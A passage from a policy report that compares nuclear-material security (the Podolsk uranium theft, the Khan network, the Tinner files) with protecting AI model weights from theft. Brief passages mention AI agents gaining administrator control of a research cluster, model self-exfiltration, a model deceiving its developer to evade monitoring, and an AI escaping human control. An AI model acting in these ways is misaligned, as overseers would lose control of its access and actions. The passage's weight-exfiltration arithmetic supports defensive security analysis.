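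The table shows how this works for a plant whose measurement error is random, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the uranium it handles in a period. The plant sets its alarm so that measurement error alone will trigger it 5% of the time.

| Uranium handled | Typical error | Alarm goes off at | Chance of noticing a 1.5 kg theft | Chance of noticing a 25 kg theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kg | 0.75 kg | 1.2 kg | 64% | Nearly 100% |
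| 1,500 kg | 7.5 kg | 12.3 kg | 7% | 95% |
| 15,000 kg | 75 kg | 123 kg | 5% | 9% |

In the bottom row, a theft the size of Smirnov's makes almost no difference to the chance of an alarm, and even a bomb's worth of uranium would usually go unnoticed. A large site therefore has to divide its stock among smaller areas and balance each one separately. It can also seal material not in use in numbered containers and count the containers, which avoids most of the measurement error.

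A plant can detect small thefts more easily by adding up its results over time, because random errors partly cancel out while thefts accumulate. Suppose a thief takes 0.4 kg a month and the typical monthly error is also 0.4 kg. After 16 months the missing total is 6.4 kg, but the typical error in the running total is 1.6 kg. A scale that always reads slightly high would spoil this calculation, since its errors don't cancel out.

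The main problem at Podolsk was probably the 3% allowance rather than measurement error. Camp estimates in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that Smirnov took about 1% of the facility's uranium, which implies a total of around 150 kg. With the measurement error assumed in the table, staff at a plant of that size would have had a fair chance of noticing the theft. But the 3% allowance put the limit at about 4.5 kg, three times what he stole. Camp recommends much lower limits, and thinks that better physical security and a rule against working alone with uranium would have helped to catch Smirnov or might have stopped him.

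### Theft by insiders

Smirnov was authorized to be in the building, which is typical of nuclear thieves. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They suspect insiders in the remaining cases too, because the material was taken without anyone noticing. Thefts by outsiders seem more likely to be discovered than thefts by insiders, since an armed raid on a nuclear site would be hard to miss, so the known cases probably don't overstate the role of insiders.

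Smirnov had also been a loyal employee for more than 25 years, so a background check would probably have found nothing wrong. Making people work in pairs is better protection, but it fails if they steal together. In 1998 a group of employees at a Russian nuclear facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it stopped them before they got any out.

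Employees can also see when their colleagues neglect security. At one Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff had to walk past two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, to leave the vault. On Thursdays, a neighbouring building made medical isotopes and released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff turned that detector off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. An employee planning a theft would have known that stolen material was less likely to be detected on those days.

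Even working equipment was less reliable than its makers thought. A security expert at an American weapons laboratory carried a radioactive test sample past one company's detector undetected in three of five tries. Researchers who studied 120 types of tamper-evident seal found that every type could be defeated, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that the usual inspection would catch. Bunn and Sagan recommend several layers of protection because an insider who knows how to beat one may still fail at the next.

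### Tracing what was stolen

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, keeps an Incident and Trafficking Database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. Nuclear Engineering International gives its totals for 1993 to 2025:

| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably connected with trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
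| Intent unclear | 1,120 | 24% |
| Probably not connected with either | 3,147 | 68% |
| All | 4,626 | 100% |

Very few of these incidents involved material that could go into a bomb. Much of the material is the kind used in industry and medicine, and some incidents involved only contaminated scrap metal. By early 2020, the IAEA had counted 290 incidents of the first type, of which only 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

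Countries report to the database voluntarily, and in 2025 only 34 of the 145 participants reported anything. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) listed 18 significant cases from the former Soviet Union up to 2001. Six of them, including the Podolsk theft, were not in the database at the time. Georgia had never officially reported the disappearance of up to 2 kg of highly enriched uranium from an institute in Sukhumi, where civil war had kept inspectors out for years.

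Three of the better-documented seizures show how differently such cases turned out:

| Seizure | Material | How it came to light | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, August 1994 | Reactor fuel containing 363 g of plutonium-239 | German police posed as buyers | A research institute in Obninsk, Russia |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg of uranium enriched to 87.7% | An anonymous caller led police to a parked car | The same institute |
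| Bulgarian border, May 1999 | 10 g of uranium enriched to 76% | Customs officers searched a car coming from Turkey | Unknown |

Investigators try to identify the source through nuclear forensics, which infers the origin of seized material from its composition. They measure its enrichment, look for impurities left by the manufacturing process, and check for uranium-236, which forms in reactors and so suggests that the uranium has been through one. They can also work out when somebody last purified the uranium. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, and purification removes the thorium, so for the first few thousand years

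thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms ≈ 0.0000028 × years since purification

A sample with 56 thorium atoms for every million uranium-234 atoms is therefore about 20 years old.

These measurements are very good at showing that two samples match. Six months before the Prague seizure, police in Landshut, Germany, recovered less than a gram of uranium with the same enrichment, 87.7%. Potter and Sokova name Obninsk as the likely source of both.

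However, investigators need samples or records from a factory to name it as the source, and the country that owns it may not provide them. Even a match with a factory doesn't identify the thief, who may have taken the uranium years later from a laboratory that the factory supplied. Potter and Sokova name a definite source for six of their 18 cases, possible sources for seven, and none for the other five. In four of the six cases with a definite source, Russian authorities had solved the theft by arresting the people involved.

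The longest-running unsolved case shows how much tracing depends on cooperation. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative news organisation, smugglers had offered identical samples of highly enriched uranium for sale over sixteen years. Five current or former US officials said intelligence agencies believed that the thieves had stolen enough for a bomb and were still looking for a buyer. But nobody in the West knew who the thieves were, partly because Russia had refused to provide information.

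### What border checks caught and missed

The United States also paid for radiation detectors at ports, airports and border crossings in Russia and elsewhere. Highly enriched uranium is hard for them to detect because it gives off little radiation, and a thin layer of lead blocks most of that. Smirnov had wrapped his containers in lead sheets for the train journey.

Customs officers at a border made only one of the discoveries on Potter and Sokova's list, in Bulgaria. The driver said he had obtained the uranium in Moldova, so it had probably crossed at least one other border unnoticed. If the material seized in Munich, Landshut and Prague came from Obninsk, it had also left Russia unnoticed. Police made most of the other discoveries through undercover operations, informants or unrelated investigations.

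The list ends in 2001, before many of the detectors were in place, so it is a poor test of how well they work. The detectors may also have deterred smugglers or forced them onto riskier routes. But the record suggests that the early thieves were most vulnerable when they tried to find a buyer. They were mostly amateurs with no contacts, and the people who showed an interest were often police. A thief who already had a buyer would have avoided that risk.

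### Why nuclear material could be controlled

All of these measures relied on the material being scarce. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium come from enrichment plants and reactors that only governments and large companies can build. Lackner and Kara (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude bomb from public information, and that access to the material is generally considered the main obstacle. Protecting a few dozen sites could therefore greatly reduce the risk of nuclear terrorism, even if bomb-making knowledge spread.

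A bomb also needs kilograms of nuclear material, so a thief has to take a lot at once or come back many times. Even a poor detector at the exit is useful against a thief who keeps coming back. At 60 grams a vial, Smirnov would have needed about 417 vials to collect 25 kg. If each vial carried a 1% chance of discovery, he would have had a 23% chance of being caught while taking the 26 vials needed for the amount he actually stole, but a 98% chance while taking all 417.

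Taking uranium leaves less of it behind, which makes accounting possible. It also means that any uranium the police recover is no longer a danger, whereas copies of stolen model weights could survive on other disks after a seizure. Nobody else could use the 2.7 kg in a bomb after Czech police found it in Prague, or the uranium from Ulba once it reached Tennessee.

### Did the programmes prevent thefts?

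Between 1992 and June 1995, ten cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium from the former Soviet Union came to light. There were no confirmed cases for the next three years, with the possible exception of Sukhumi, where the uranium might have disappeared at any time between 1992 and 1997. Some analysts attributed the lull to Western aid and better policing. Others thought professional smugglers had replaced the amateurs and were better at avoiding capture.

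The number of known cases is not enough to determine whether thefts became rarer or were discovered less often. Suppose that 30% of thefts were discovered in the early years, so that the ten known cases represented about 33 thefts. If both the rate of theft and the risk of discovery had stayed the same, the chance of seeing no cases in a later period of similar length would have been less than one in 100,000, so at least one of them almost certainly changed. But if the share of thefts discovered had fallen to 5%, there would have been an 18% chance of seeing no cases even with just as many thefts.

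The timing also suggests that the American programme does not deserve all the credit. The Energy Department's main programme began only in 1995, and most of its equipment cannot have been working by that summer. Russian workers' circumstances may have mattered more. Smirnov said he would never have stolen anything without the economic crisis, and that other people gradually adjusted to it.

New cases appeared from 1998 onwards, but they do not prove that the upgrades had failed. A Russian official suggested that 3.7 kg of uranium offered for sale in Elektrostal in 2000 might have left its factory in the mid-1990s. The same could be true of the samples that smugglers kept offering to buyers. Better security at a site does not affect uranium already stolen from it, and a new accounting system can't reveal losses from before its first reliable inventory.

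Official Russian figures don't help much either. One senior official spoke of 52 thefts of nuclear material in 1999, and another of at least 23 attempts in 2000. Some Russian journalists and analysts suspected that the government had invented or altered a reported seizure of about 3 kg in St Petersburg to have something to tell the IAEA.

The amounts recovered are only partly reassuring. In the cases on Potter and Sokova's list, the authorities recovered about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium, of which only about 7 kg was close to weapon-grade. That is less than one bomb's worth, from a stockpile large enough for tens of thousands of bombs. But an undetected loss of 0.01% of Russia's highly enriched uranium would be 62 kg, enough for two bombs if it were weapon-grade.

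The case for the programmes therefore depends mostly on what they changed at particular places. It is strongest for Project Sapphire, which moved uranium from Ulba to Tennessee, so it could no longer be stolen from Ulba. It is also fairly strong for basic improvements inside Russian plants, since Smirnov relied on unguarded exits, generous loss allowances and being left alone with the uranium. Nobody knows how many thefts these improvements prevented, but at about $25,000 per potential bomb, stopping even one theft large enough to make a weapon would have made them worth the money.

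## The Khan network: nuclear weapon designs that could be copied

A thief has to carry nuclear material away but can copy a weapon design, just as he can copy model weights. In the best-documented case, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to other countries. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the uranium-235. Thousands of them, connected in groups called cascades, can make highly enriched uranium for bombs.

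### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

In 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power plants. Two years later he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help, and spent about two weeks at Urenco's site in Almelo translating German documents on its newest centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers, and soon took charge of a secret enrichment project. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

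Pakistan needed much more than the designs. Khan bought parts from European companies, including one in Switzerland where the engineer Friedrich Tinner managed exports. In March 1979, American diplomats complained about Swiss sales, but Swiss officials kept approving disputed exports, according to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019).

The bomb design came from China. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, writes in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) that Pakistan acquired plans in the early 1980s for a warhead that China had tested in 1966. Pakistan developed smaller and lighter warheads from this design and tested its first bombs in 1998.

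### What Khan sold

Khan began looking for foreign customers long before those tests. In January 1984 he offered centrifuge technology to Libya, which decided it lacked the money and skilled people, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya's nuclear programme. Khan's network of engineers, dealers and factories eventually had three main customers.

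| Buyer | Main deliveries | What it received | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to mid-1990s | Drawings and sample parts for an early centrifuge, parts for about 500 more, and drawings of a newer type | Enriched uranium in a cascade in 2006 |
| Libya | 1991 to early 2004 | 20 early centrifuges and parts for 200, two newer ones and many parts, about 2 tonnes of uranium gas, and a bomb design | Gave up the programme in December 2003 |
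| North Korea | Around the late 1990s | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, and training | Showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 |

The Libyan entries are the most reliable because Libya opened its sites and records to inspectors. Most of what outsiders know about Iran's purchases comes from Iran's own statements to the IAEA. The North Korean figure comes from the 2006 memoir of Pakistan's then president, Pervez Musharraf.

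Goods ordered by one customer sometimes went to another. A UN embargo in 1992 interrupted Libya's first deal and left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists saw some of it there and took delivery of part of it. Iran also had a document about making uranium metal parts for a bomb. According to Arab News, Iran says it never asked for the document and found it among other papers it had bought.

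### The ship to Libya

In August 2003 workers at a Malaysian factory shipped five containers of centrifuge parts. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the CIA had infiltrated the factory, and spy satellites followed the shipment to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. In early October the ship's owner agreed to divert it to Taranto in southern Italy, where investigators removed the parts.

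On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reported at the time that American officials called the seizure a factor. It was probably not the only one, because Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March.

Libya's cooperation exposed far more of the network than the cargo could have. Inspectors received the bomb design, interviewed officials and learned in detail what Libya had paid. In February 2004 Khan publicly confessed to supplying Libya, North Korea and Iran. That September, police in South Africa seized most of an enrichment plant that Libya had ordered, according to the Mail & Guardian (2006).

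Even with a source inside the factory, the interception was only a partial success. The cargo was the factory's fourth shipment, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, and Business Recorder describes another that reached Libya undetected in March 2004. The bomb design had also arrived without being intercepted, about two years before the *BBC China* sailed.

### The Tinner files

By the late 1990s Friedrich Tinner's sons, Urs and Marco, were working for Khan's network too. Swiss prosecutors opened a case against the sons in October 2004 and added their father the following year. Investigators searching the family's computers found encrypted plans for smaller and more advanced warheads than the one sold to Libya. Albright says these would have suited Iran and North Korea, which were both struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles.

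The CIA had probably copied the files already. According to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, its agents broke into Marco's house on the night of 21 June 2003 and spent two hours copying his computers while colleagues met him at a hotel in Liechtenstein. The family had started working for the agency under a million-dollar contract dated three days earlier, but Albright believes they never mentioned the warhead plans. The CIA may not have found the plans among the encrypted files, since the US government began asking Switzerland for them only in 2006, after the IAEA told it about them.

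The United States wanted Switzerland to hand over the files or destroy them, and to avoid a trial that would reveal the family's work for the CIA. On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet used emergency powers to order all the evidence destroyed, including material unrelated to bomb design. When President Pascal Couchepin made this public in May 2008, he said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep the plans, Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed* reported.

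Officials shredded papers, smashed hard drives and burned 1.9 tonnes of evidence at an incinerator in Bern. The destroyed material included about 900,000 computer files, or 500 gigabytes, according to Albright and Rietz, *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* (2012). IAEA staff supervised the destruction and could request files to study beforehand. Officials destroyed the last documents on 6 June 2008, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) judgment *1B_265/2009* (2010).

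Six months later a prosecutor found another set, according to the Swiss parliament's oversight committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte, *Jahresbericht 2009*, 2010). The police had copied their report and 39 binders of attachments in 2006 to save the prosecutors the work, and the prosecutors had archived and forgotten them. The binders held 103 pages of bomb plans, or 58 without the duplicates. The search had also missed copies that the federal courts had received during appeals.

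Switzerland asked the IAEA to take the sensitive papers, but the agency refused. It advised that Switzerland could keep the bomb plans under strict control for the criminal case, and that destroying them afterwards would be safest. The cabinet wanted to burn them immediately, and in July 2009 armed federal police stopped an investigating magistrate from reaching them. The cabinet eventually agreed to wait for the verdicts. Officials burned the copies in March 2013, more than five years after the original order, and gave a few papers on enrichment to the IAEA, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

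### Was Switzerland right to burn them?

The justice ministry said that, in the wrong hands, the remaining pages could be used to build nuclear weapons and endanger millions of lives. However, an IAEA expert who examined them told the head of the parliamentary inquiry that they did not contain all the knowledge needed to build a weapon. An incomplete design could still save a weapons programme a lot of work.

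The Swiss parliamentary inquiry *Fall Tinner* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, 2009) concluded that burning everything was disproportionate. The cabinet had not considered the risk until sixteen months after the justice ministry learned of the plans. It also never discussed an American proposal to give the plans to a nuclear-armed state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors keep using them. The design found in Libya had set a precedent for this when it went to Washington under IAEA seal.

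Destroying the files prevented anyone from stealing them from Switzerland, but it did not affect copies elsewhere and may have made those harder to trace. International inspectors wanted the files to help them unravel Khan's network, according to The Tech's *At U.S. Prodding, Switzerland Destroyed Kahn Network Data* (2008). At the Tinners' trial in 2012, the judges could not establish how much the family had earned, partly because most of its accounts were gone. Those accounts might also have helped identify other customers.

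Police who seize stolen weights would have an easier decision because the developer still has the original. The police could delete the stolen copy and keep the messages, payment records and server logs.

### Do other copies survive?

Other people probably have copies of the designs. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the digital files, and asked how anyone could recover them without knowing who had them. *Nuclear bomb blueprints for sale on world black market, experts fear* (2008) reports that investigators believed the network had copied the plans to its computers in Dubai. Albright and Rietz report suspicions that the Tinners still have secret designs, and note that Switzerland had shared evidence with many other governments.

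The IAEA found that members of the network had access to substantial information about making a nuclear weapon, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran. It warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". These sources do not identify any buyers of the newer warhead designs, so it is unclear whether the network ever sold them.

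### How much Pakistan's leaders knew

In his 2004 confession, Khan said he had acted without the government's authority. Pakistan pardoned him and kept him under house arrest for several years. He later said he had only followed orders.

Albright and Rietz put little trust in this later claim because Khan was trying to repair his reputation. They think he dealt with Libya and Iran without authority and went beyond what the government had approved for North Korea. Albright says Pakistani officials were genuinely shocked when an IAEA official told them about the warhead plans in Switzerland.

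But some Pakistani officials may have known more about Khan's dealings than others did. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter that Khan had supplied, apparently written by a North Korean official in 1998, which described payments of more than $3 million to senior Pakistani officers. The officers denied taking the money, and Pakistani officials called the letter a fake. Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge parts to test in 2005 but never let foreign investigators question Khan, so outsiders could not check either version of his story.

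Either answer is worrying for anyone who expects a state to guard weights it has stolen. If Pakistan's leaders approved the sales, a state chose to pass on what it had stolen. If they did not, they also did not stop one of the state's most trusted scientists from selling its secrets for years.

### What held the buyers back

Libya had money, a willing supplier and a bomb design, but it never came close to building a bomb. Before it bought anything from Khan, its technicians had spent about a decade trying to build a centrifuge with a foreign expert's help, without getting one to work. Khan's network delivered 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, but Libya did not test one successfully until October 2000. It began assembling three cascades but finished none.

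Libya then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer type. RUSI estimates that a plant of that size needed about a million parts, or 100 for each machine. Large deliveries began in December 2002 but included no rotating parts, which are the hardest to make.

Libya was also short of usable uranium. It had 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, in principle enough for hundreds of bombs, but could not turn it into the gas that centrifuges need. The network supplied about two tonnes of this gas. If it was natural uranium, a finished plant could have made about 6 kg of weapon-grade material, a quarter of what a bomb needs. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not have made the bomb's components either.

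Iran and North Korea, which had stronger industries and more engineers, eventually enriched uranium, but Iran took 19 years to get from its first drawings to a working cascade.

### A Khan network for weights

Stolen weights could spread in the same way. A spy agency might steal a model for its government, and one of the engineers who run and study it might then sell a copy. The Khan network is a single, notorious case, so it is poor evidence of how often this would happen. Fear of punishment might not prevent it, since Pakistan pardoned Khan and most of his associates avoided prosecution. Albright and Rietz hope that the Tinners' convictions will deter others, but the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from the network, and the sons were sentenced to no more time than they had already served.

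A stolen AI model might lose its value much sooner than Khan's nuclear designs did. Khan offered centrifuges to Libya about eight years after leaving the Netherlands, and his network sold Libya the Chinese bomb design about 35 years after China tested it. If the developer has already released the stolen model, it might be worth buying for only about three months, until free models catch up. An engineer who waited for years would have nothing to sell, but the short window is also a reason to sell quickly.

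Buyers could also judge stolen weights more easily than nuclear weapon designs. Libya felt the information it bought in 1991 was not worth the price, and says it never tried to use the bomb design. Someone selling a model could let buyers test it with difficult questions before they paid, without giving them the file.

Khan's network was unusually exposed because it sold equipment as well as information. It involved about 50 key people, used suppliers in 13 countries, and had to send its products by sea. Albright believes the bomb design was mainly an incentive to buy the much more expensive centrifuges. A sale of weights needs only a seller, a buyer and an internet connection, so there might be no factory to infiltrate and no ship to stop. The seller and the buyer would also both have reason to keep quiet, unlike the LLaMA leaker, who made the model available to everyone.

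Bomb designs differ from model weights mainly in how much more the buyer needs to use them. A bomb design is useless without a weapons programme, and Libya worked on enrichment for two decades without producing any enriched uranium. Weights need only chips and software, so control of chips is the main remaining obstacle. A buyer who already had sixteen suitable chips and a few good engineers could have a trillion-parameter model running within days.

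## Cooperative measures against stolen weights

Most of the nuclear measures that kept uranium inside a building would also help keep weights inside a data centre. The measures for dealing with stolen uranium work much less well for stolen weights, because a thief can keep other copies. After a theft, defenders have more to gain from controlling the chips a thief needs and fixing the flaws the stolen model could exploit.

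### The nuclear measures, applied to weights

| Nuclear measure | Equivalent for weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving material to fewer sites | Keeping weights in fewer data centres | Yes, but developers are adding sites |
| Vetting staff and making them work in pairs | Vetting, and two approvals for any transfer | Yes |
| Material accounting | Measuring the data that leaves | Only in this altered form |
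| Blending uranium down | Encrypting the file so that it runs only on certain chips | Partly, but the hardware is not ready |
| Detectors at borders | Scanning internet traffic | No, because a thief can encrypt the file |
| Nuclear forensics | Model fingerprints | Yes, if someone can test the suspect model |
| Undercover buyers | Undercover buyers | Yes, against thieves who want to sell |
| Recovering stolen material | Seizing disks | No, because other copies may remain |

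Keeping the weights in fewer places leaves fewer ways to steal them. If each data centre that holds a model has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 10% with five sites and 33% with twenty. Developers are moving in the other direction. Anthropic, for example, expects its new computing capacity to come from more providers. A developer could still keep an unreleased model at one or two sites, because only its own staff use it.

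Insider controls also carry over well. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models asks developers to run background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, and to train staff to report insider threats. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the code also asks developers to isolate models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. Background checks would probably have missed Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium at Podolsk. A rule that two people must approve every transfer is harder to get around, and software can enforce it without relying on colleagues to stay in the room. However, an administrator might be able to switch the rule off, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster.

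Material accounting in its original form fails because copying a file leaves no shortfall. A developer can instead look for a surplus in the data leaving its buildings. At the 5,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, and about four bytes per token, a pair of servers sends out 20 kilobytes of text a second, so a thousand pairs send out 1.7 terabytes a day. A thief who hid a one-terabyte model in 1% of that traffic would need 58 days to get it out, or 19 months at a site with a hundred pairs. Real data centres also send out images, software and backups, which give a thief more traffic to hide the model in.

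Police could use undercover buyers much as they did against uranium smugglers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes sting operations in a list of 28 ways to enforce a possible future ban on some AI research. Stings could catch a gang trying to sell stolen weights, but not a spy agency that wanted to keep them.

### Shared standards and help for weaker developers

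American companies mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their weights. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, looked for alternatives in seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or a means of enforcement. The report rates four approaches for AI:

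| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Inspectors audit all high-risk developers and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet the standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium certifies companies that pass an outside audit | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
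| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried the first three approaches on AI developers. Government-enforced standards would offer the best protection against nation-states, partly because the government would test companies by trying to break into them. The other approaches let a careless developer opt out, which is a serious weakness when several companies have models of similar quality. The two main US state laws don't fix this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers left third-party audits out of both the New York and the California law.

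A thief can choose the easiest target, so helping the developer with the weakest security may reduce the risk of theft more than improving security at the strongest. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of losing their weights in a year and a fifth has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one theft is 35%. Halving the risk at all of the first four lowers that chance only to 33%, while halving the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 22%.

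The United States paid for fences and scales at Russian nuclear plants for a similar reason. For AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's penetration testing and staff vetting. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA) help developers and data centres detect intruders, and that the government run a small pilot to find out what highly secure inference would cost. American companies might welcome free help, but a foreign developer might be as reluctant to let the NSA into its network as Russia was to let Americans into its closed cities.

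### Can developers keep states out?

Some people doubt that any of this would stop a determined government. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sets out their case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, though he disagrees with it. A defender has to guard every way in, because an attacker needs only one. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and it succeeded even though Iran took the plant's security very seriously. Strong security also slows research. When the nearest competitor is only a few months behind, a company can't accept measures that halve its speed or drive its researchers to a rival.

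Brundage concedes much of this and thinks most algorithmic insights would be too costly to protect, because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. But weights are large, and hardly anyone needs a copy of them. Even the developer's researchers can do nearly all their work by sending requests to the model. A data centre could therefore let data out through only a few channels, which would carry only certain kinds of data at a limited rate. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights, and skilled testers would repeatedly try to steal them.

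Brundage's first example of successful security is nuclear weapons, which governments have spent billions of dollars to keep out of the wrong hands. Brundage also cites the private keys that underpin encrypted internet traffic to show that security can work for something billions of people use, since the owners of these keys routinely keep them from thieves. Model weights are harder to protect than private keys, however, because a key is tiny and can stay inside a device that performs one simple operation, while a large model has to run across many chips, using software that engineers keep changing.

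The vault also depends on confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. When Brundage wrote the post, this did not yet work for full-size commercial models. The 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still lists it as something to implement and ranks it fourth in importance.

Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That might deter a criminal, but a state without enough chips can't recreate the model at any price, and a state in a hurry might pay extra to steal it and save time. The pessimists are right about current security, which is at or just below SL3 at both OpenAI and Anthropic. For the future, Brundage's case is strongest for unreleased models, which need few connections to the outside world and would give a thief the longest lead. It is weaker for models that run in dozens of data centres and serve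 millions of customers.

### Who has to report a theft

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American developer stops work on a powerful model until it has better safeguards. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues developing the model without those safeguards. The paper lists what the government should do in the first 48 hours of another scenario, in which an AI system escapes human control, but for the theft it discusses only detection and prevention, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights. It recommends resident inspectors at AI companies, a hotline staffed by specialists, and regular emergency drills.

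A quick warning after a theft could still reduce the harm. Software makers could look for the flaws the model can find, cloud companies could check suspicious customers, and other developers could search for the same intruder. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

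Under this proposal, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. If the developer had argued that its filters block dangerous requests, a theft of the weights would qualify, because the thief could run the model without them. But the proposal covers only publicly deployed models, so it would miss the theft of an unreleased one. Ortega says that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too.

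Existing rules differ most in what they count as an incident:

| Rule | When developers must report stolen weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
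| EU code of practice | If the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Ortega's proposal | If the theft weakens a claim in the national security case | 24 hours |

The California definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law. If a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would normally have no duty to tell California, even if it noticed the theft on the same day. The 24-hour deadline would not change this, since it applies only to events that already meet the definition. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, so California might learn of a model's escape without learning of a theft by spies.

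An earlier version of New York's law listed theft, inadvertent release and escape of weights among the incidents that developers must disclose, according to National Law Review and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's narrower definition instead. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

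Under the European code, developers must report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

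The code is voluntary, but it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its drafters expected the obligations to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

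Fifteen days is about a sixth of the three-month lead that a released model has over open-weight models, so a thief who moved quickly could do a lot before California learned of the theft. Reporting deadlines also don't shorten the time before the theft is discovered, which may be much longer, as it was in the SolarWinds attack.

Developers can also warn each other. In June, Meserole (2026, *The AI Security Landscape*) told a congressional subcommittee that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement could help one member recognise an intruder who had just stolen from another, but it leaves out Chinese developers and smaller Western ones.

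Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share. Uncertainty about the law has already limited what they tell each other about distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article argues that sharing narrow information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably be legal, but that company lawyers are cautious. American regulators resolved a similar uncertainty about sharing cybersecurity information with a joint statement in 2014, and Congress wrote the policy into law the next year.

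### Measures after a theft

Once the weights are gone, each of the available measures works on some pathways and misses some thieves.

| Measure | What it slows most | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprints | Onward proliferation | A state that runs the model in secret |
| Removal by hosts | Onward proliferation through publication | Private buyers, and anyone who has already downloaded the model |
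| Customer checks by cloud companies | Misuse and autonomous operation on rented chips | A thief who owns chips or rents through a front company |
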